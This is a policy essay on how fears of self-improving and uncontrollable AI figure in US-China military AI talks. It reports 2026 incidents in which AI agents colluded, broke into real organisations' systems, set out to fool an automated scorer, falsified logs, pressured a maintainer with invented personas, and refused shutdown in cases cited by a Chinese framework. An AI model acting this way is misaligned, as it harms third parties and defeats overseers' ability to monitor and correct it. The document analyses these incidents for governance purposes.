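# Fears of self-improving and uncontrollable AI in great-power military AI negotiations

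## The two fears and the negotiations they enter

Rival governments negotiate over military AI to settle who may order an attack, what one side owes the other when a system goes wrong and, more rarely, how fast anyone should build the technology. Two fears about AI itself have entered those talks. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building their successors. The other is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The two are often mentioned together, but either can happen without the other.

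AI can become uncontrollable without improving itself. Suppose a navy sends armed drones to shadow foreign ships in a strait, and the drones open fire on one. For some minutes no officer can direct or stop them, though their software has not changed since it left the factory. Recursive self-improvement can also occur without any weapon being involved. Suppose a laboratory's AI system designs its successor in a week, while the engineers need a month to check the design. If the engineers hold back each successor until they have checked it, they progress more slowly but keep control. If they use it unchecked, perhaps because a competitor would, they can no longer be sure that they can correct it.

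### How AI could come to improve AI

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this step must repeat, with one system building a second, which builds a third. Ord includes both systems that edit their own files and systems that build an entirely new one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise uses "self" to refer only to the shape of the loop, so no single program has to rewrite itself. The improving system could be a whole company of AI agents, engineers and automated tests.

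The test for such a loop in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is whether the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. More AI-written code does not prove that they do. Companies today can measure only a precursor, AI R&D automation, which is the share of AI research and engineering that AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sets a higher bar, requiring a system to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote in June 2026 that it had not yet reached that point.

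Even if AI can improve itself, progress may not accelerate, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a number, *r*, the returns to research effort, to weigh the growth of a fully automated research workforce against these diminishing returns. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. The paper cites estimates from historical data of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

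An intelligence explosion is far from certain. The estimates rest on limited data, experiments may need ever more computing power, and a single frontier training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. Researchers still disagree about when an explosion might happen and whether it is possible at all, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

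The feared end point is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. However, the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* explains. An "SI dialogue" between governments is therefore not necessarily about superintelligence.

Self-improvement can weaken human control even if no AI rebels. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to catch faults and eventually lose the expertise to recognise them. Chan and colleagues add that a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from its makers', could corrupt the successors it builds. Anthropic also describes better outcomes, in which people keep choosing the research directions or well-aligned systems solve safety problems that people have not. Self-improving AI could therefore plausibly become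 uncontrollable, but nobody has shown that this is inevitable.

### What people lose when they lose control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, surveyed the literature and found that even writers who discuss the subject at length rarely say what control is. They describe several competing positions:

- Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, use this definition.
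- AI systems operate outside human control. The International AI Safety Report, a large expert assessment, takes this line.
- AI systems actively undermine human control, or "scheme", which roughly means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to obey.
- People gradually lose influence as the economy, culture and the state stop answering to their preferences. No system has to escape. Authors who hold this view mostly speak of disempowerment.
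- Nobody can lose control of AI, because nobody had it in the first place.

Their own proposal starts from people instead of machines, and defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly reach and then reach them reliably. This requires the freedom to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and subordinate parts whose goals fit those of the whole. In this sense, people can lose control to AI far below superintelligence, even if the AI gains none. The definition also makes control relative to who has it and at what level. It is so broad that courts overwhelmed by AI-made evidence count as a case of lost control, which makes it of little use to an arms negotiator.

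Official definitions differ too, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two of them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Safety Report's definition also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The drones in the strait would not meet the Safety Report's definition, because their software is hardly general-purpose and the navy recovers them when the fuel runs out. They would count under Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), in which American experts require only that humans be unable to direct or oversee an AI system. (Chinese experts have compiled a parallel glossary.) So a definition with wide backing among AI safety researchers excludes the case that a defence ministry would probably think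 of first.

The EU code and the Brookings glossary both list self-improvement as one possible cause of losing control of AI, which may help explain why people treat the two fears as one.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) responds to the disagreement by grading events on their severity and on how hard the harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" does some harm and people contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example. The drones would be a deviation if the matter ended with an apology, and something worse if it started a war. Stix and colleagues also found that defence documents use the phrase for unrelated events, such as an adversary taking over a nuclear weapon, the theft of information, or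 a near-miss in air combat. Two delegations could therefore agree to prevent "loss of control" and have quite different events in mind.

Human control of force is a narrower idea. It requires a person to take part in decisions to use weapons, but does not cover how anyone develops AI. The Brookings glossary defines a demanding version, "meaningful human control", under which operators must make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the attack is lawful. Under this definition, designers must also have tested the weapon, and operators must be trained to control it.

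Specialists also distinguish between systems with a human "in the loop", who must approve an action, systems with a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene, and systems with no human in the loop. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar replying to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, warns that the human often gives only formal approval, with little real opportunity to step in. A weapon that waits for approval may be out of control in practice if the officer has four seconds to decide. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further intervention once someone has activated it, may still do exactly what its commander wanted.

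### Three objects of negotiation

Leaders have found human control of force the easiest subject to discuss. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This rule addresses the fear of an uncontrollable drone in the strait. It does little about recursive self-improvement, since two states could obey it perfectly while their laboratories raced towards superintelligence. Bessent made the same distinction, calling the AI race and the rule on human involvement "two very different" components, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

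Loss of control bears directly on incidents that cross borders, whether the system belongs to an army or a company. If an AI agent broke out of a test in one country and attacked computers in another, the victim would have to decide quickly whether the attack was accidental or deliberate. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes shared definitions, routine exchange of information, a procedure for notifying the other side, and a joint review afterwards. People can also lose control of the crisis itself. The Brookings glossary calls a crisis "out of control" when governments have little confidence that they can tell which of their own actions will escalate it. Self-improvement matters less here, although Chan and colleagues also want states to report early signs of an intelligence explosion.

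The fear of recursive self-improvement belongs in negotiations over limits on AI development. States could agree on pacing, which means slowing frontier AI so that safety work can keep up, or on a moratorium, which halts one kind of development, usually that of superintelligence. They could also cap how much capabilities may increase within a given period, one of the options that Chan and colleagues raise. The fear of losing control also applies to these negotiations, in the graver sense of a general-purpose system that nobody can bring back under control. A government gives up far more by accepting such limits than by accepting a rule about weapons, because the limits restrict its country's most valuable companies.

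The proposals differ in their instruments as well as their objects. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, which need not be written down or binding. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* proposes developing common expectations about acceptable military uses, such as rigorous testing before a system is fielded, and dismisses a renunciation of military AI as unachievable. Sun wants some norms to work as taboos, with "red lines" around uses that are strictly off limits.

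A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or a notification, lowers the danger of misreading a rival without limiting its arms. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the AI dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 as confidence-building measures. She does not count them as arms control because they have no enforcement or verification (a way to check that another party keeps an agreement) and do not restrain either side's innovation. A binding limit on development would be arms control, or close to it.

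### Who talks, and where

The United States leads in AI and, in Bessent's words, "must stay ahead". Trump ranks China second, and AI is central to China's latest five-year plan. Russia's AI industry doesn't match either country's, but Russia has a vast nuclear arsenal and takes part in the UN talks.

These states meet in several kinds of forum:

- At leaders' summits, presidents can settle a principle in one sentence and leave the details to others.
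- In bilateral dialogues, officials work on definitions, channels and procedures; unofficial "Track II" versions bring together scholars and former officials, as Brookings and Tsinghua University have done since 2019.
- In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva, states work by consensus, so that a single government can block a result.
- At voluntary summits, such as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments sign declarations that bind nobody.

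### A motive to agree and a reason to race

Fear of a runaway AI system can give rivals a reason to agree. If such a system would harm both of them, neither gains from the other's accident, and restraint can benefit both even if they are enemies. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who also replied to Sisson, argues that the United States and China share an interest in keeping very powerful systems under human control. He lists work on this separately from his weapons proposals, to be pursued in parallel.

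Fear can also give great powers a reason to distrust each other or to race. An intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and Chan and colleagues warn that this prospect could tempt rivals to act first, or threaten to. A pause creates another temptation because, as Anthropic points out, whoever quietly continues while the others stop could take the lead. A government that hears its rival call for a slowdown may therefore suspect a trick.

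How a government views superintelligence depends largely on whether it expects the makers to stay in control. If it expects them to lose control, it shares its rival's interest in nobody building one. If it expects them to keep control, it sees superintelligence as a prize and fears the rival's success more than the rival's failure. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" fits the second belief. A fear of recursive self-improvement without an equal fear of losing control therefore seems to push states towards a race.

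In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make its rival less safe and provoke a response. Xiao (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University who was also replying to Sisson, takes the concept from the American political scientist John Herz, who set it out in 1950. Because no authority stands above states to protect them, and each is unsure what the others intend, each arms or shields itself, and all become less secure.

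Xiao sees the pattern in AI. Washington restricts technology exports and screens foreign investment, citing national security, and Beijing sees these measures as containment. That gives Beijing a reason to build faster at home, which Washington can take as proof that it was right to worry. Her examples of provocation are mostly American, and an official in Washington would surely add Chinese ones, but the mechanism works the same way whichever side began. It depends on both sides mainly wanting to be safe. If one wants dominance, the other's suspicion is correct, and reassurance will not end the contest.

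AI makes reassurance hard even between states that want only to be safe. Kahl calls this a double problem of distinguishability. Software with military uses, such as tools for cyberattack, is likely to sit in both civilian and military networks, and an outsider can hardly tell a drone that carries AI from one that does not. Sharing enough information to reassure a rival may also expose secrets or weaknesses. A laboratory that automates its own research is probably even harder for foreign observers to assess, since the same computers could be improving a safety tool or a weapon.

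## What AI systems have been observed to do

Outsiders rarely see what AI systems do inside a laboratory, but in the summer of 2026 two American developers and a British government institute published detailed accounts of what their AI agents had done without permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps on its own, using software tools. A negotiator who wants to show that loss of control is already a practical problem would start with these accounts. There is less evidence on self-improvement, and it consists mostly of figures that companies compile about their own work.

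### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into software and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI ran it in environments it believed were sealed, and switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Most of the trouble came from a research model that the company never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI reported in August that the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

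Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work alone but found a way to communicate, sending each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over a weekend, the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, copied private code and gained administrator powers over part of its network. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research.

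Because of a mistake in the test, many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. They soon worked out how to produce the proof without breaking in, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would inspect the record of their work and disqualify them. So they set out to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, contradicting a July report in Fortune (2026) that they did it to steal the answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to evade, so they could have passed with the proof they already had.

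Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but took part because it would help the group. Some even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. At least a fifth showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that the investigators examined contained falsified entries, all small. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents meant to deceive the scorer and not the people in charge, though a false record misleads anyone who reads it.

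OpenAI had several warnings. Agents began leaving each other messages in May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of them later that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Engineers closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but by the next day the agents had found other routes.

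Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not begin the investigation that uncovered its link to the intrusion until 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity inside its network. The two companies compared evidence on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

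Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. It meets the Brookings glossary's definition, because for several days nobody at OpenAI was directing the agents or knew what they were doing. It does not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because there was a clear path to regaining control. OpenAI shut down the family of research models in stages, ending on 29 July with a version it had at first overlooked. On the scale that Stix and colleagues use, it was probably a deviation. The agents got as far as they did mainly because people did not notice them or did not understand what they had noticed. The events of early July are more worrying, because people did intervene with repairs and the agents got around those repairs within about a day.

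### Three more cases

The Australian case is harder for a sceptic to dismiss than the one in which a model hacked after OpenAI removed its safeguards and told it to, because nobody had asked the Australian agent to attack anything. In June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the data. The agent got around the block and took aggregate health statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. This agent also lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

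OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest run dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the tests.

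Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and carried on each time.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and the harmful software that it released ran on 15 outside systems.
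- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had broken in.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were pursuing their assigned task under a false belief that the company had given them. That seems fair for most of what happened, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had recognized that the belief was false. Anthropic also sees slight evidence that newer models behave better, but cautions that three incidents outside a controlled experiment cannot establish this.

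One reason for that caution comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release. In July it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

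AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Some of its instructions also wrongly implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But in some runs the agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve it legitimately. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but one agent's sustained effort accounts for most of the actions, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of the rate elsewhere. AISI found no resulting harm and says it cannot yet tell how far the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

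The AISI case is probably the most useful of the four to a diplomat because a government tested models from two competing companies and had no product to defend, although it did have to explain its own mistakes.

In all four cases the agents were trying to finish the job they had been given. The accounts therefore support the fear that agents will break limits, deceive people and cooperate without permission when a task is hard. They offer much less support for the fear that a system will hide long-term aims of its own, and none of them describes an AI system building a better one.

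### How much AI research AI does

The most concrete figure on self-improvement comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. The index estimates the share of Anthropic's AI research and engineering that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of progress.

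The two findings are compatible, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI takes over 26 days' worth of the work. Even if the AI finishes its part instantly, the remaining work still takes 74 days, so the project goes only about 1.35 times faster. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times faster, the pace rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

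However large *k* becomes, this factor cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *s*). Even if AI did half the work instantly, the pace would only double.

This rough model treats the index as a share of working time and assumes that the tasks are done one after another. It leaves out any help that AI gives people with the remaining tasks, which would make the true gain larger, and the time people spend checking the AI's work, which would make it smaller.

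The formula also shows why a modest gain today is weak evidence about the future. The ceiling on the speedup is 2 times when AI does half the work, 5 at 80%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%, so most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. These may include choosing what to study, judging whether a result is sound, and waiting for a long experiment to end. Views on how near recursive self-improvement is therefore depend a good deal on how hard these tasks are expected to be to automate. Someone who expects AI to take them over as quickly as it did the first quarter of the work will think an intelligence explosion could be close. But it is possible to accept every number in the index and not expect one soon, on the grounds that the remaining tasks are different in kind or that computing power will limit their automation. Chan and colleagues take an intermediate view, that the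 threshold is still ahead but probably near.

Even a share of 99% would not prove that a feedback loop exists, because the index measures who does the work and gives little information about how much the work achieves.

It also has a weakness as evidence between governments, because Anthropic decided what "leading" means and used its own models to make the ratings. An AI company may want to look advanced to investors and in control to regulators, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. A rival state could reasonably accept that the share has risen steeply but put little weight on the exact figure.

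### Telling an accident from an attack

An accident of this kind can look exactly like an attack, which is a practical problem for governments. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an "attacker" and a campaign that an autonomous agent system ran from end to end. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but did not know which model was behind it, or whether someone had removed the safeguards from a commercial model or used a freely available one. The commercial models that Hugging Face first tried to use for its analysis refused to help because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

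Nothing in the agents' conduct showed that the breach was an accident. OpenAI later wrote that they had behaved much as human attackers do in coordinated operations. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", but he said so on the day OpenAI came forward, five days after the first disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

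OpenAI held the best evidence of intent, which was the agents' instructions, their written reasoning and the design of the test. Two American companies on good terms could exchange information within hours. If the agents had instead broken into a Chinese ministry, the United States would have had to show Beijing the inner workings of an unreleased model to prove that the break-in was an accident. Beijing would also have had to believe that the records were genuine, although the agents had falsified some of them.

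The owner may not know either. From 11 to 20 July, OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. If a foreign government had asked during those days, the company would have denied responsibility in good faith, and the American government would presumably have repeated the denial. After the truth came out, it would have been hard to tell that denial from a lie.

A state that carried out a deliberate intrusion could also now blame a stray AI agent more believably, because it could point to several real accidents as precedents.

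The delays in 2026 varied widely, and in two of the cases the affected organisations had noticed nothing until the developer told them.

| Case | Who noticed first | When those affected learned the source |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but could not identify its source | About nine days after the attack began |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a later review | About twelve weeks after the intrusion |
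| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, in a later review | Up to three months or so afterwards; Anthropic had not yet reached one of the three organisations when it published |
| AISI's tests | AISI's security staff, within about three days | Before AISI published its report |

Australia's experience suggests that even allies handle news of AI intrusions badly. OpenAI had documented its agent's intrusion into Medicare by 12 August, but wrote to the Australian authorities only on 10 September. It used an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the message arrived, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in parliament. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government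 also had to ask why its own systems had missed the intrusion.

A hotline such as the US-China incident channel of September 2026 could shorten the last part of this delay, but only once the sender knows that something has happened. To know that, developers have to monitor their agents as they work, which neither OpenAI nor AISI was doing adequately in July. OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that it now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. In November, Australia announced that it would require companies to report such incidents immediately. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) points out that the announcement did not define when a model is out of control.

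### Whose evidence this is

Most of what anyone knows about these incidents comes from the organisations that caused them. The main exception is the investigation by METR and Redwood, which had access to some 1,300 records of agents' work, including their unedited reasoning. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions and a period ending on 13 July, which excluded both the earlier incidents in training and the later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read it. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but the investigators state that, apart from cases they flag, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

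They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, both of which a negotiator would want to know. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that fully investigating these questions could take weeks or months.

All the agents known to have misbehaved in these four cases ran on American models. No published account appears to describe agents from a Chinese developer, or from any country's armed forces, breaking into another organisation's systems. In the closest Chinese case, which was milder, researchers working with Alibaba reported that ROME, an agent they were training, had used the company's own processors to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

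The lack of published Chinese and military cases is poor evidence that none have occurred. Anthropic found its six runs only because it searched through more than 141,000, and OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion while reviewing what it described as billions. An organisation that does not search will not find such cases, and an armed force that finds one has good reason to classify it. The imbalance in the published record could damage a negotiation, because Chinese officials can cite a series of American accidents while American officials can cite only suspicions about China.

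It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to military systems. It has almost no bearing on armed drones, whose software is usually much narrower than a general-purpose agent's. It is more relevant to cyber operations. OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that the safeguards on their public products would have detected or blocked what their agents did. A military unit that wanted an agent to attack foreign networks would have to do without many of those safeguards, because they exist to prevent attacks. The unit would probably also want the agent to be persistent and good at working with others, and OpenAI had trained its research model to have these traits.

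## What officials, experts and publics in rival states say they fear

Chinese officials do not describe runaway AI as a foreign problem, even though most of the AI accidents reported in 2026 happened at American laboratories. Like many American researchers, they now say that AI must stay under human control. But the fears expressed in the two countries differ. Chinese official texts list runaway AI as one of many dangers, along with political rumours, job losses and foreign export controls. In the United States, the gravest warnings come from people who build the technology, while the president talks mostly about the danger of coming second.

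### A Chinese word with several meanings

The Chinese term for "loss of control" is *shikong* (失控). Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, wrote the entry on it in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the Chinese counterpart to the Brookings glossary. He found no established definition in Chinese writing about AI, so he started from the everyday word, which has two dimensions: a system no longer follows set rules or human intentions, and people can no longer operate and manage it.

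A system may keep to its rules but work so fast that nobody can supervise it, or it may break them and be easy to switch off. Li's definition is met if an AI system fails to pursue the objectives that people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. This is so broad that a shop's chatbot that hands out refunds by mistake would meet the first condition. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would meet both.

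Li then puts some very different cases under this heading, including two from the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding Chinese document of September 2025. In the first, which the framework does not rule out, AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, then gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. The second is loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, where the AI does exactly what a terrorist asks of it.

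Li also suggests applying to AI systems two tests that lawyers use to decide when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. It has "effective control" only if it gave direct orders for the acts in question. The choice of test could affect whether a state is held responsible for an accident. Suppose a military cyber unit trains a swarm of agents and plans an operation against one network, but the agents also break into a hospital. The state would probably have to answer for the hospital under the first test, but under the second it could say that nobody ordered that break-in.

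The related word *kekong* (可控), "controllable", is just as ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, notes that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, cites a newspaper headline stating that both AI and anxiety about technology must be controllable.

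Chinese officials and experts do not seem to see these meanings as competing. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, says Framework 2.0 protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. On this view, a rumour that brings crowds onto the streets and a model that copies itself to a foreign server are both failures of control.

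This ambiguity has already appeared in summit diplomacy. After Trump and Xi met in November 2026, Bessent spoke of keeping humans involved in military decisions. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, with no mention of the military, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's phrase is broad enough to cover AI development and Chinese censorship as well as the use of force.

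### What Chinese officials have written

Xi made his most prominent statement on 17 July 2026, when he launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. In his speech at the opening of the World AI Conference, he said that AI must always be under human control and called for governments to keep refining their measures to "forestall loss of control" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026).

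According to Arcesati, this is Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. In January he gave a similar warning about future technologies in general. She is not sure he means misaligned systems, as AI safety researchers do. His reference to "inherent and secondary" risks suggests he might, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself.

Most of Xi's speech concerns economic growth, open-source software and help for developing countries. Right after the sentence on human control, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Washington justifies its chip restrictions on national security grounds, so the same paragraph contains both the fear about human control and a grievance against the United States.

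In September, reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the warnings from American AI researchers. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the faster AI develops, the more important it is to strengthen safeguards against its "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). This is almost certainly a different translation of Xi's sentence from July. Chinese officials repeat approved wording, so many such statements may amount to only one piece of evidence.

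A standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has issued a new version of its AI safety framework each September since 2024. Version 2.0 includes the principle that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and it proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

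Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for a domestic audience, although its official English translation suggests that the drafters were writing for foreigners. The committee released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though a UN meeting was due the following week, and the first version had already led to technical standards inside China. The framework is therefore better evidence of real concern than a speech to foreign guests, because Chinese engineers and regulators are supposed to act on it. However, it covers nearly thirty risks, and the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far has been control of political content.

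Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. According to a Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, this version discusses actual cases of models that deceived their evaluators or refused an order to shut down. It also recommends giving every AI agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, with human approval for high-risk actions. It lists threats to state ideology and "cognitive warfare" as risks of AI, and classes supply cut-offs caused by foreign export controls as an inherent safety risk.

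The Chinese list of fears includes the American one, so OhmyNews slightly oversimplifies when it concludes that Americans fear technology escaping from people, while China fears it escaping from the order of state and society. But if an American delegation came to discuss AI safety under the Chinese definition, US chip controls could be on the agenda.

Officials also differ in what they emphasise. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on 央广网, the website of China's state radio, quotes an official of the internet regulator who named polluted training data, back doors in open-source components and poor testing of safety guardrails as gaps in current practice. Engineers could work on all of these ordinary problems without considering whether a machine might seek power.

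Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, listed six risks of AI in an article that etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026) summarises. None of them is an AI system escaping its makers. The first risk is to political security, which hostile forces could threaten with faked videos and mass-produced rumours. The second is cyberattacks, where he names American models, and the third is leaks of secret data. For the fourth, he accuses certain countries of holding back others' technology in the name of national security. The last two are strains on social governance and changes in warfare.

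Chen writes that whoever uses algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield, citing the use of AI in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought AI to decide and act faster than their adversaries. Neither man speaks for the Chinese military, so this is indirect evidence of how its officers think. If it is right, those officers fear a slow or inferior AI at least as much as an uncontrollable one.

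In November 2026, a few days before Xi received Trump in Shenzhen, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie scholar, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

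There are some reasons to be cautious about the warning. Some Chinese readers take its key phrase to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and some may regard the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The text also did not call for anyone to slow down.

Leaders of Chinese AI companies describe recursive self-improvement as a goal. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem to have started believing in AI that matches people, but not in superintelligence. If so, their calm is understandable, because they would expect self-improvement to level off near human ability.

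### The United States and Russia

The starkest American warnings come from inside the AI industry. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said progress should be slower and that competitive pressure does not justify recklessness. This fear led to calls to pace AI development, including a July 2026 letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* and a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

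In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by demanding a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Both were addressing how companies develop AI, while Liao fears its use in war. He expects that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations, and that deadly mistakes will recur until a catastrophic one forces everyone to think again. He also complains that few concrete scenarios yet exist of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

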